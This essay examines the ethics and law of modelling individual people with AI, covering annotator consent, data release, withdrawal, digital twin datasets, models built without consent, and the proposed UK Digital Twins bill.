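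A crowd worker's freedom to refuse depends partly on money. Díaz and colleagues cite research from the 2010s that put median earnings on Mechanical Turk at about $2 an hour, with only 4% of workers earning more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. In one survey, 94% of crowd workers said they had had work rejected or had not been paid. Some platforms let customers keep labels they have rejected, so a worker's labels could be used to train a model even though the worker was never paid for them. Workers who complain risk being blocked by the customer.

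Whether annotators can do the job without agreeing to be modelled is a better test of valid consent than how much they are paid. Low pay can't invalidate consent by itself, or poor people could never agree to anything, and a large payment is also hard to turn down. Under the GDPR, consent is less likely to count as freely given when a contract depends on it and the contract could be performed without that use of the data. A developer that needs only majority labels doesn't need a model of each annotator, so it can pay annotators for their ratings and ask separately for permission to model them. If the model is the whole purpose of the project, the developer has to tell annotators before they start work, when they can still easily refuse.

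Payment can also discourage people from leaving a study partway through. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui et al., 2025) paid participants $27 for four surveys and another $10 for completing all of them. The depression questionnaire was in the third survey, so anyone who stopped there out of unease lost the bonus. The bonus is small and such bonuses are common, but paying it in proportion to the number of surveys completed would leave people freer to stop.

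Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet. Díaz and colleagues ask developers whether annotators can later remove their data, and give the example of an imaginary team that collects toxicity ratings of 20,000 tweets. The team tells annotators in advance that they won't be able to withdraw their data, because it deliberately keeps no link between them and their responses. This is a reasonable trade-off for an ordinary dataset, but jury learning requires linking all of a person's labels to one another. A team that keeps these links could give each annotator a random code at the end of the task. Annotators could later send their codes to have their records deleted, without giving their names.

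### How much to release about annotators

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of detail at which developers publish labels. Each more detailed level makes disagreement among annotators easier to study, but also makes the annotators easier to identify.

| What the developer releases | What users can study | How it could expose an annotator |
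|---|---|---|
| The majority label | Only the result | Rarely, unless nearly all the other labels are known |
| The share of annotators who chose each label | Which items are contested | Someone who knows the other labels can work out the last one |
| Each annotator's labels, under an ID | Who regularly disagrees with the majority | A few known labels may single out the record |
| Each annotator's labels and demographics | Which groups disagree | Demographics may single out the record, and labels may reveal what is missing |

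Prabhakaran and colleagues urge developers to release each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and to include demographics when they can do so responsibly, though they do not say what counts as responsible.

They argue for releasing more annotator data because a majority vote hides how much individual annotators disagree with it. For eight labelling tasks, they measured how closely each annotator agreed with the majority, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the disgust task, 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3. Around a third of the 1,481 annotators in a sentiment dataset agreed very little with the majority. In that dataset, White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, while differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant.

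The racial gap matters for fairness, but it is small compared with the variation within each group, where scores typically differed from the average by about 0.26. Most of the disagreement that a majority vote hides is therefore between individuals in the same group. This evidence makes a stronger case for publishing individual labels than for publishing demographics alongside them.

However, a serious argument against hiding annotators' backgrounds is that it also hides whose views a system reflects. Gordon and colleagues imagine an activist who wonders, after an AI system removes their posts, whether its annotators had different politics. In the toxicity collection, the annotators of a typical comment were 74% White. A Black user who objects to a moderation decision could not learn this from a file containing only majority labels.

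A company could address much of this complaint by publishing the composition of its annotator pool and its juries, the verdicts, and the model's error for each large group, while keeping individual labels and predictions private. The activist could then see whether conservatives outnumbered liberals without learning how annotator 4127 votes. Outsiders still could not measure disagreement within a group or try a different way of combining the labels, but researchers who need to do so could apply for the individual records. The hypothetical team in CrowdWorkSheets requires applicants to give their affiliation, contact details and intended use, and looks most closely at projects that put demographics into a model.

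The people whose inclusion justifies releasing more detailed data are often the easiest to identify. The moderators in the jury learning study chose juries with 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors found among the annotators of a typical comment. But Orlikowski and colleagues counted only 23 non-binary people among 5,002 annotators from the same collection. A system that followed the moderators' wishes would repeatedly use predictions about the same few people. Díaz and colleagues warn that efforts to include marginalised groups can become exploitative if developers pay too little attention to how others will use the data. The jury learning interface does not fill seats from a group with fewer than a minimum number of annotators. Gordon and colleagues set this minimum so that the system could draw enough different juries, but raising it would also protect privacy.

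Another option is to collect less information about annotators. Fleisig and colleagues predicted toxicity ratings from demographics and from a short survey about people's online habits and their experience of toxic content. Without any information about the annotator, the average error was 0.88 points on a five-point scale. Using either demographics or the survey alone reduced it to 0.79, and using both reduced it to 0.69. A developer could therefore use only the survey, leaving out questions about race and religion, and keep almost half of the improvement.

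Fleisig and colleagues call the survey non-invasive, which is a little generous because it asks whether people have been targets of toxic content. The answers may also give clues to the demographics they replace, as Jaggi and colleagues warned. There may be even less reason to ask about demographics if a model already has a person's labels, since Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding demographics to them brought no significant gain. However, a developer who collects no demographics can't fill a jury by group or check whether the model serves some groups badly.

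Honest documentation matters whichever level a developer chooses. In the example answers in CrowdWorkSheets, an imaginary team tells annotators that it has taken steps to prevent anyone from linking their responses to their demographics. The team then releases every response with the annotator's demographics attached, after merging categories so that nobody is unique. Díaz and colleagues don't present these answers as a standard, but a real annotator who read both would have reason to feel misled.

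### Restricted interviews and a public dataset

Two large digital twin projects asked American adults to spend hours providing personal information, but on different terms. Park and colleagues restricted access to the data, while Toubia and colleagues published it.

| | Park and colleagues | Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,052 | 2,058 |
| Pay | $90, plus winnings from games | $37 |
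| Ethics review | Approved by Stanford's board | Judged exempt |
| Who can get individual survey answers | Researchers who go through an access process | Anyone |
| Interviews | Not released | None |
| Commercial use | Prohibited | Permitted by the licence on a public copy |

Park and colleagues let participants withdraw at any time and promise to honour removal requests, as far as they can, for 25 years after the study. They also promise to tell participants about significant changes in the models' abilities that affect privacy. Participants agreed only to academic use, and Stanford holds the data. This restriction also stops the authors who founded Simile from using the interviews at that company.

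The terms still leave gaps. For someone who was 18 in 2024, the promise to remove data expires in their early forties. A withdrawal also has to apply to the model that the researchers fine-tuned on participants' answers, and to the de-identified survey answers and simulation results that they share with approved researchers. An access process gives Stanford a record of whom to contact about a withdrawal, but to check whether recipients follow the terms, Stanford would have to audit them, or keep the data on its own servers and log how people use it.

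Twin-2K-500 contains each participant's religion, party, income, and answers to questionnaires on anxiety and depression. The ethics board classed the study as exempt because it combined harmless behavioural tasks with questions to adults. This reasoning describes taking part fairly well, but it doesn't address what others might later do with the answers. The dataset has no names, but it includes answers to 14 demographic questions. Even if each question had only two equally common answers, there would be 16,384 possible combinations, about eight for every participant.

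Other people have already reused the data. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes a service that uses these twins by default. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), an early version of their paper, Peng and colleagues say they released the full data from their new studies of the same participants. In *Database Report* (2025), the journal version of the original paper, Toubia and colleagues hope for research on applications such as targeting, negotiation and mental health counselling. Someone who answered a depression questionnaire for a university study might not have expected their answers to help an advertiser. How informed their consent was depends on whether they knew anyone could build a twin from those answers.

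Withdrawing has little effect once such data is public. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, another user has uploaded a copy of Twin-2K-500 that had 200 downloads in one month. Its description lists no way for participants to withdraw. The copy's Creative Commons licence lets anyone redistribute and adapt it, even commercially, and nobody can revoke the licence for people who already have the data. The original researchers could delete a participant from their own version and ask others to do the same, but they have no list of who downloaded the data.

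Open release makes research on digital twins easier to check, and Toubia and colleagues argue that private data makes it hard. Anyone can rebuild the twins that produced Peng and colleagues' unfavourable results, but outsiders can't test Park and colleagues' interview twins in the same way. Most checks don't require unrestricted downloads, though. Toubia and colleagues could have released the questionnaires, code and average results to everyone, and individual answers only to researchers who agreed to delete them on request. Other scientists could still have tested the twins.

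### A sample notice

The Dublin team might show Maria a notice like the one below before she rates any comments. The right-hand column gives the source of each clause.

| Notice to the annotator | Where the clause comes from |
|---|---|
| We will use your ratings to train a model that predicts how you personally would rate other comments. Moderators will see the predictions under a random number. | Park and colleagues, who told participants that AI would simulate them; the sentence on moderators is added |
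| Your ratings could reveal things you have not told us, such as your religion or politics. We don't know how likely this is, and future AI may make it easier. | Gordon and colleagues; the warning about future AI is from Park and colleagues |
| Some comments contain slurs or threats. You can stop at any time. | Díaz and colleagues |
| We will pay you for every rating you finish. You can say no to the personal model and still do the task. | Added, so that refusing costs nothing |
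| We ask about your background only where we need to. Before sharing your answers, we merge them into broad groups so that nobody is unique. | Fleisig and colleagues on asking less; Díaz and colleagues on merging |
| Researchers can apply for individual ratings without names. They must tell us their plans and may not use the ratings commercially. | Prabhakaran and colleagues on individual ratings; Díaz and colleagues on applications; Park and colleagues on commercial use |
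| Keep the code below. Until 2051, you can use it to have us delete your ratings and the part of the model that represents you. The rest of the model may keep traces until we retrain it. We will ask researchers to delete their copies, but we can't undo published results. | Díaz and colleagues on having a way to withdraw; Park and colleagues on the 25 years; the code and the warnings are added |
| If you give us an email address, we will tell you about new uses of your ratings and new privacy risks. | Díaz and colleagues on updates; Park and colleagues on new risks |

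The team should store the email address separately from Maria's ratings, because it would make her easier to identify. The team should also promise only what it can do. For example, a team that had already published the individual ratings would have to remove the clause about applications and tell annotators that it can't recall copies.

Annotators who are paid by the task have a reason to click past a notice that a model will predict their opinions. Toubia and colleagues used comprehension questions to make sure participants understood the bonus for completing all four surveys. A team could use similar questions to check that annotators understand the notice.

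## Models built without the person's agreement

Anyone with enough of a person's emails, chess games or survey answers can build a model of that person without contacting them, and a consent notice doesn't protect someone who never sees it. The model might not expose a secret, because everything in it may already be public. The person could still have good reason to object, and not always because of privacy.

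### Rehearsal, replacement and reputation

McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a journalist who spends several days practising an interview on a model of you. In another example, a job applicant does the same with a model of the interviewer, trying out a boastful style and then a modest one. The applicant might also discover that the interviewer likes baseball and went through a difficult divorce. Normally people get only one attempt at a conversation and have to reveal something about themselves to learn intimate things about someone else, but the model removes both limits.

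Learning about the divorce is an invasion of privacy. The rest of the rehearsal mainly threatens the interviewer's autonomy, because the applicant works out beforehand how to steer the decision. This isn't always bad for the interviewer, since an applicant who learns to start with relevant experience saves them both time. But an applicant who learns to make up for a lack of merit with sympathy about divorce bypasses the interviewer's judgment.

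Rehearsal works only if the model can predict how someone will react to something new, and the models in HugAgent were poor at detecting when new information had changed a person's mind. Rehearsal is more promising in chess, where a model can learn from thousands of recorded games. A player could have a superhuman chess program play the model to find weaknesses that no human would think to test.

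Imitation can also cost people their income. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine an online tutoring company whose most popular tutor has an unusual style. The company uses a model of her when she is ill, finds that customers like it just as well, and stops employing her. Automation usually replaces people who do generic work, but this tutor had no substitute until someone copied her style. She is wronged mainly by losing pay and control, since the same model could benefit her if she ran it herself. A chess coach, for example, could sell practice games against a model of himself at a discount and charge more to play in person.

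The loss is harder to measure for annotators. Jury learning uses 100 juries of twelve, so it predicts 1,200 ratings for each comment. Annotators didn't lose pay for all of these, because no platform would have bought that many real ratings. But a platform that would otherwise have hired twelve people avoids paying them, and the people whose judgment it imitates receive nothing.

The tutor's reputation may suffer too. If her model gives students rude replies, parents may think less of her even though they know it is a model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that this risk can grow as models become more accurate. When an imitation is good, people take its remarks as evidence about the person instead of blaming the software, as they do for a poor imitation's odd remarks.

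The risk probably falls again once a model is nearly perfect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as the tutor. If 40 answers are wrong and people believe a tenth of all the answers, they form about four false beliefs about her. If ten are wrong and people believe 80%, they form about eight. If one is wrong and people believe every answer, they form one. Digital twins that match about 73% of someone's survey answers could therefore damage reputations more as they improve, at least for a while.

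Errors that many models share could also damage a group's reputation. If models of people from one minority all make the same mistake, users may take it for a real characteristic of that minority. Each model represents a different person, so the matching answers look like independent evidence.

A model can also keep predicting opinions that the person no longer holds. Suppose Maria rated jokes about religion harshly in 2022, but has since left the Church and would now give the joke about communion wafers 0.6 out of 4. The model still predicts 3.6, which raises the average of a twelve-person jury by a quarter of a point. Her reputation is safe if moderators see only a random number in place of her name, and she never had a right to vote on the platform's decisions. But she has lost some autonomy, because she has less control over what counts as her opinion.

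An old survey doesn't have this effect, because readers can see that it records what Maria thought in 2022. But the model produces new judgments of comments written this week and presents them as hers. A developer could reduce the problem by asking annotators to re-rate a few comments each year and dropping from the juries anyone who doesn't reply.

### The case for allowing such models

People have always predicted one another. Employees guess how their manager will react, lawyers read a judge's past rulings, and chess players study their opponents' published games. Anyone who speaks in public can expect others to study what they say. One view is that a model only does the same thing faster, and that a prediction that would be acceptable from a person is also acceptable from a computer.

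One reply is that models work on a much larger scale, but the number of people isn't decisive. Chi Onwurah MP (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, says that a few platforms now have models of billions of people. She compares this to "Stalin-like surveillance" with paper files. However, a service that recommends films to a billion willing customers may treat each of them as well as a service with a thousand customers does.

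The number of times someone can practice on a model of one person seems more important. A friend can suggest what to talk about on a first date, but a model of the other person would let someone rehearse the date fifty times. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compare this to *Groundhog Day*, a film whose hero relives the same day until he gets it right. In chess, they are less concerned if each player has a model of the other than if only one does.

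Another reply is that people can use these models against the modelled person's interests. That alone can't make a model unethical, because chess players prepare to beat their opponents and few people object. But a chess opponent chose to enter the tournament and is probably preparing too. The comparison with chess doesn't justify a shop practising its sales pitch on a model of a shopper who made no such choice.

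The defence is weakest when the data is private. It is an argument about public statements, so it doesn't apply to Maria's ratings, which she never published, or to the interviews in Park and colleagues' study, whose participants agreed only to academic use.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that even a model trained on public data might require consent, because it can give advice about specific situations that the person never expected. This seems too strict for politicians. Suppose voters train a model on an MP's speeches and voting record to predict how she will vote on a housing bill. They are examining her public conduct, so she shouldn't be able to forbid it. It would be harder to defend a lobbyist who used a model trained on the same speeches to learn which flattery works on her.

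The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2024), in *The ethics of personalised digital duplicates*, propose conditions that people with different moral views could accept. They define digital duplicates as partial, at least semi-autonomous recreations of real people. Under their *minimally viable permissibility principle*, making and using a duplicate is permissible if it meets five conditions:

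- The person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
- It has at least some positive value.
- People who interact with it know what it is.
- Its makers take appropriate steps to limit harm.
- The situation doesn't require the real person to be present.

The tutor's model does not meet the consent condition. Consent has to cover continuing use, because someone like Maria might have agreed in 2022 and object now. The last condition matters when a decision gets its authority from the person who makes it. For example, a model shouldn't sentence anyone, even if it predicts a judge's sentences accurately.

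If every acceptable model had to meet all five conditions, the voters would need the MP's consent. A program that only predicts votes is arguably not autonomous enough to be a duplicate, but the same would be true of jury learning. The principle is more convincing as a description of clearly acceptable uses than as a test that every individualized prediction model must pass.

### Whether "digital twin" is a good name

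The term "digital twin" comes from engineering, where it means a virtual model of a physical object, such as a turbine, that sensors keep up to date. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that the term is misleading for language models that imitate people. By the engineering definition, a car's dashboard display is a digital twin, but even a precise three-dimensional model is not if it never changes. A model of Maria that nobody has updated since 2022 isn't one either. Keeping it up to date would make the name more accurate but would require collecting more data about her.

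Annoni and colleagues take "twin" to mean that the person and the system are separate but strongly similar. They consider three kinds of similarity. The *behaviourist* kind requires only that the person, or others who know them well, would recognise the output as something the person might say. The *representational* and *phenomenal* kinds require more than similar output. Annoni and colleagues conclude that current systems have none of the three, and warn that the name "twin" could lead grieving families and patients to trust the systems too much.

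Park and colleagues' most detailed survey twins were closer to the person than to a generic simulation, but Peng and colleagues' were not. A survey twin's user wants to know whether the person would answer yes or no, so recognisable output is the wrong standard for it. Researchers can check a twin's answers against the person's real answers, which they withheld from it. Annoni and colleagues say it would usually be impossible to check whether a system gives exactly the response a person would have given, which is true of a chatbot that imitates someone who has died. "Prediction model" is a better name than "twin" because it doesn't imply that the answers are accurate.

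### The UK bill on digital twins

On 9 September 2026, Onwurah introduced the Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill, which would require consent for digital twins. She used the ten minute rule, which lets an MP make a short speech asking to bring in a bill. Few such bills become law, and Howse (2026) reported in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says* that this one was unlikely to pass without government support. The next day, UK Parliament's page for the bill, *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026), listed its second reading for 13 November.

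Onwurah's *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* provisionally defines a digital twin as a digital replica or electronic representation of an individual. The twin is meant to simulate human appearance or "cognitive performance", and has characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences. The definition doesn't require accuracy, which is sensible because poor imitations also attribute false opinions to people.

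The bill's long title is broader and refers to software that uses or holds personal data "for the purpose of modelling the preferences or behaviours of a person". Chi Onwurah MP's press release is broader still, and says the definition will cover any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences.

These differences matter for a film service's recommender system. It models what a customer likes, so both the long title and the press release seem to cover it. But the company could argue that the provisional definition excludes the system because it only ranks films and doesn't simulate anyone's thinking. Onwurah probably wants to cover recommender systems, since she lists likes, purchases and streaming preferences among the data that platforms use to make twins. If they were covered, shops and streaming services would need explicit consent for ordinary recommendations, and many customers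 would probably agree without reading the request.

A jury learning model fits the provisional definition better, because it represents each annotator separately and simulates their judgment. It can't hold a conversation, but the definition gives speech and interaction only as examples. However, the bill's long title refers to personal data, so the bill might not cover a company that receives the embeddings without names and has no realistic way to identify the annotators.

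Any of these versions of the bill would cover a pollster's twin built from one respondent's earlier answers if the pollster can identify the respondent. The pollster could avoid coverage by using demographic personas instead, unless a persona's description fits only one person.

The definition also seems to cover uses that few people would want to ban. An employee might practise asking for a raise by describing their manager to a chatbot and asking it to reply as the manager would. The imitation is an electronic representation of an individual with a personality, so the employee would need the manager's consent. The voters would need their MP's consent too.

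Exemptions could solve this, but Onwurah's two examples, educational research and people who have died, don't cover either case. "Educational research" could also mean any research at a university, which would exempt a British version of the Dublin project, or only research about education, which would not.

For adults, the bill would use the standard of explicit consent in Article 9 of the UK GDPR, which covers sensitive data. Companies can often justify ordinary profiling by their legitimate interests, without asking for consent. The bill would remove that option for digital twins. Onwurah quotes the UK GDPR's general definition of consent, which accepts a "clear affirmative action", but explicit consent normally requires a clear statement of agreement. The final text should specify which standard applies.

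Under Onwurah's proposal, children under 13 could not consent to a digital twin. UK law already lets children agree to an online service's use of their data from age 13, and parents can agree for younger children. Onwurah doesn't specify whether parents could also consent to a digital twin for their child. If they couldn't, a toy that learns a six-year-old's preferences might be illegal. She may intend this, since her examples of the danger include smart toys and cameras in cots. If parents could consent, the age limit would change much less.

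### What likeness laws protect

Onwurah cites three of the existing laws against imitating someone's face or voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gives people a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. Denmark, as she describes it, has amended its copyright law to give people rights over their face, voice and body, and to require platforms to act quickly on requests to remove imitations. France's criminal code covers pictures and deepfakes. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a national right against unauthorised digital replicas.

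| Law or proposal | What it protects | Could it cover a text-only model of someone's opinions? |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark's amendments | Face, voice and body | No |
| France's criminal code | Pictures, and identity in deepfakes | Probably not |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | Only if someone uses the person's name |
| NO FAKES Act, as introduced in 2025 | Highly realistic copies of a voice or visual likeness | No |
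| UK digital twins bill | Appearance, knowledge, personality, values and preferences | Yes |

In Tennessee, the tutor could probably object if the company sold lessons under her name or in an imitation of her voice. She would have a much weaker case if the company gave a text-based AI tutor an invented name but kept her jokes and her way of explaining fractions. None of the likeness laws would help Maria, because jury learning doesn't use her face, voice or name.

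The laws also differ on people who have died. Under the ELVIS Act, a person's rights pass to their heirs, so a company that wants to imitate a dead singer's voice needs permission. The UK bill might exempt models of dead people altogether.

A property right in faces would be hard to extend to opinions, because many people share the same opinions, whereas most faces are distinctive. Tom's views are typical of his group, so a model that predicts him well may predict thousands of others equally well, and none of them could reasonably claim to own it. Novelists, biographers and satirists also imitate how real people think. A law about the use of personal data avoids some of these problems, because it can depend on whose data the developer used and whom the predictions are about, rather than on who owns an opinion.

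### Telling people that they are dealing with a model

Consent protects the modelled person, while disclosure mainly protects the people who interact with the model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious, so the company would have to tell parents that its text-based tutor is an AI. The Act also requires disclosure of deepfakes, but it defines them as images, audio or video, which excludes text. Neither rule requires the company to explain that the AI imitates a particular tutor, or whether she agreed. Parents need both facts to decide whether to use the service, and whether to blame her if the AI is rude.

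Even a model that someone makes of themselves can mislead others. McIlroy-Young and colleagues discuss a person whose model answers their emails more politely than they would. Labeling the emails as AI-written wouldn't reveal the added politeness. They also ask whether a thank-you note from a model deserves the same gratitude as one the person took the time to write.

Disclosure shouldn't always include the modelled person's name. If a system removes a comment based on predictions of how a jury of annotators would vote, the commenter should learn that no real people voted, how old the annotators' labels are and whether the annotators agreed to be modelled. Naming the annotators would expose them to retaliation without telling the commenter much more about the decision.

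The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that people in the UK are often unaware that AI is affecting them and their rights. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that individuals should know "when AI is being used in the decisions that affect you". A duty to inform people would help the user whose comment was removed.

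It would do little for a person when a journalist rehearses an interview on a model of them, because the journalist already knows it is a model and the AI makes no decision. Only a duty to tell people that they have been modelled would help the person being interviewed. A consent requirement like Onwurah's would in effect create that duty, but it would be hard to enforce against a journalist who practises alone on a laptop.
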